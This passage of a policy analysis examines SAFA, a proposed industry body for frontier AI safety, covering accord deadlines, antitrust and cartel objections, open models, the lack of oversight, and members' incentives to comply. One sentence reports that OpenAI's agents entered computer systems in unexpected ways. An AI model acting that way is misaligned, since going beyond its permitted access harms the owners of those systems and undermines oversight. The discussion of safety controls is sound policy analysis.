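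The Facebook case also shows how slow this method is. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the resulting order. It would have to show that the company had misled people, which is hard if the company openly admits missing a deadline. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord and has said that the president sets federal AI policy. The FTC is therefore unlikely to pursue a signatory while the White House is content.

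On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
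| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

By January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings. According to CNA, the controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July. SAFA is unlikely to have certified any auditors before the companies' deadlines, so the six will probably choose their first auditors without it.

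### The charge of a cartel

In Cohere's 13 September post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing them. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

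Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest too. A cartel normally restricts output to raise prices, whereas a testing rule would at first add costs for the companies that proposed it. Hassabis's plan had a government supervisor and enough independent directors to outvote the industry. SAFA has no government supervisor, and nobody has said whether it will keep the independent majority. These safeguards matter because an industry-run body can favour its largest members, as the American brokers' association did before 1996.

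The auditors may not be independent enough either. The American Conservative points out that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that funder, has a job at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These connections don't show that an evaluation was wrong, but a critic could use them to dismiss a favourable one. SAFA could answer part of the objection by publishing rules on auditors' funding and personal ties.

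### Can competitors agree on safety?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so antitrust law could limit what they do through SAFA. Amodei thought the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

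Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his reasoning that regulation can make it harder for new companies to enter a market, and an exemption would then let the established ones cooperate with less threat from newcomers. He said this was his personal opinion.

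Other antitrust officials say companies can already cooperate legally on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under Biden, said the law does not prohibit genuine work on safety and security. In 2014 the department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, since this reveals little about prices, output or business plans.

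The same reasoning would allow SAFA's members to exchange jailbreaks and accident reports, and probably to test models together. It does not clearly cover an agreement on when to release a model or how fast to develop the next one, because that limits what competitors produce. Hassabis's proposal included both kinds of cooperation. A 30-day review falls between the two, since it may delay every member's product by about the same amount of time. Members would face less legal risk if the body only reported its findings and left each company to decide what to do.

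Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. A writer in Lawfare similarly argues for clearer protection. Official guidance would help, but it would not stop private lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

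The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed, and executives may support a slowdown in public but each decide separately what to do. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive, though, and the fear of one helped to empty the insurers' net-zero alliance. An American statute on cooperative research offers protection that Holland & Knight describes as only partial. It limits damages for research ventures that notify the government and, since 2004, for organisations that write standards through an open process. The protection for standards organisations doesn't cover the companies taking part, so it might help SAFA more than it helped Google.

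### Small developers and open models

Smaller companies have reason to fear rules that larger competitors write. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the government was not publishing its own framework for frontier models. The American Conservative argues that only established companies can easily afford heavy regulation, and that open models may be those companies' most serious long-term competition.

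Hassabis proposed exempting every model that scores below the benchmark threshold. This protects start-ups and universities but creates a safety problem. He told Axios that within 18 months the hacking abilities of today's best models, along with graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open models beyond any government's control. If the body raises the threshold as the leading models improve, it will exempt models as dangerous as last year's best. If it keeps the threshold fixed, it will soon have to test nearly every developer's models.

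Open developers would also have trouble meeting Hassabis's call for companies to fix critical weaknesses after release. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own computers, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies. Nearly all the checking of open models has to happen before release, so a fair standard might require more testing of them, which would be a heavier burden on companies with less money.

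### No supervisor

As planned, SAFA would have no supervisor like the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA. A developer whose model failed SAFA's tests could complain only to SAFA itself or to a court, and a member of the public who thought the tests too easy could not ask any official for a review. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Supporters can reply that a private body could be working within months, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. A body without legal powers would also avoid the constitutional lawsuits that FINRA and the horse-racing authority face. The nuclear operators' institute spotted the trouble at Peach Bottom without legal powers, but it took a federal regulator to close the plant, and AI companies have no comparable federal regulator. The freeze of June 2026 showed that the government could stop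 a model, but a company cannot easily plan around a power that officials improvise.

### Would a member obey?

Under the condition for obedience given earlier, a member follows a rule only if the rule's cost is small enough relative to what the member would lose by leaving. Suppose a company releases one important model a year, and each would earn $5 billion a year more in profit than the one it replaces. If Hassabis's 30-day review delays the release by the full 30 days, it costs the company about $410 million. SAFA would know at once if a member skipped the review, so the chance of detection is 1, and at d = 0.9 a member will bear a cost of up to nine-tenths of what it would lose by leaving. The company will therefore wait only if membership is worth at least $457 million a year more than the alternative.

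It is hard to see how membership would provide so much value. The Frontier Model Forum already supplies warnings about jailbreaks, and a company could leave SAFA without leaving the Forum. Hassabis expected prestige to attract developers, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have plenty. Members might hope that officials who trusted SAFA's tests would not freeze their models. That benefit would have to be large, because a company gains nothing by waiting 30 days to avoid a freeze of two and a half weeks. The review would delay releases much less if SAFA tested a model while the company was still doing its own tests, and a voluntary scheme probably depends on this overlap.

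A member can hide an accident inside its laboratory more easily than it can hide the release of a model. If SAFA had only a one-in-twenty chance of discovering an unreported accident each year, a member would report one only when its losses from lawsuits and bad publicity would be below about 31 per cent of what it would lose by leaving. Evaluators working inside the company would raise that chance, which is a reason to think Amodei's first proposal matters more to SAFA than any penalty.

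Expulsion would also be hard to use. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss. If SAFA started with three members who shared its costs equally, expelling one would mean losing a third of its income and access to some of the models that most need testing. The other two would still be bound by rules that a competitor could now ignore. SAFA could make the threat more believable by recruiting more members and collecting several years' fees in advance.

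A company that left SAFA could stay in the United States rather than move abroad and rebuild its data centres. It could keep its promises under the White House accord, hire its own auditor and let CAISI test its models, as Meta and Nvidia already do. At present, SAFA's main competition is a set of weaker commitments that the US government has approved.

Government recognition could give companies a stronger reason to accept SAFA's rules. If a company needed SAFA's approval to sell a new model in the United States, and its American profits were $10 billion a year, it would accept rules costing up to $9 billion. Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring that approval, and a public agency would then have to supervise SAFA to satisfy the courts. The bills before Congress at the start of December rely instead on government evaluators or licensed assessors, so SAFA's own certificates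 for auditors might have little value.

Some recognition could come from the states. Tam, in *United States*, notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SAFA-approved auditors might win that work more easily, but state law decides whose audits count.

Britain's may be the most receptive foreign government. Its testing body, the AI Security Institute, offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to contribute to industry-wide standards and says that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. But in November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims. Their report suggests that Parliament may not be satisfied with a private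 certificate for long.

Elsewhere, SAFA's findings would at best serve as evidence. A company could show them to the EU's AI Office, which would still make its own decision. Australia plans its own regulator, and Piper Alderman reports that it will come with "significant penalties". On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, which an association of three American companies can hardly provide. China's regulators run their own assessments, and no Chinese company is known to be involved in planning SAFA. A Chinese developer would have reason to submit a model to SAFA only if a country where it wanted to sell required SAFA's approval.
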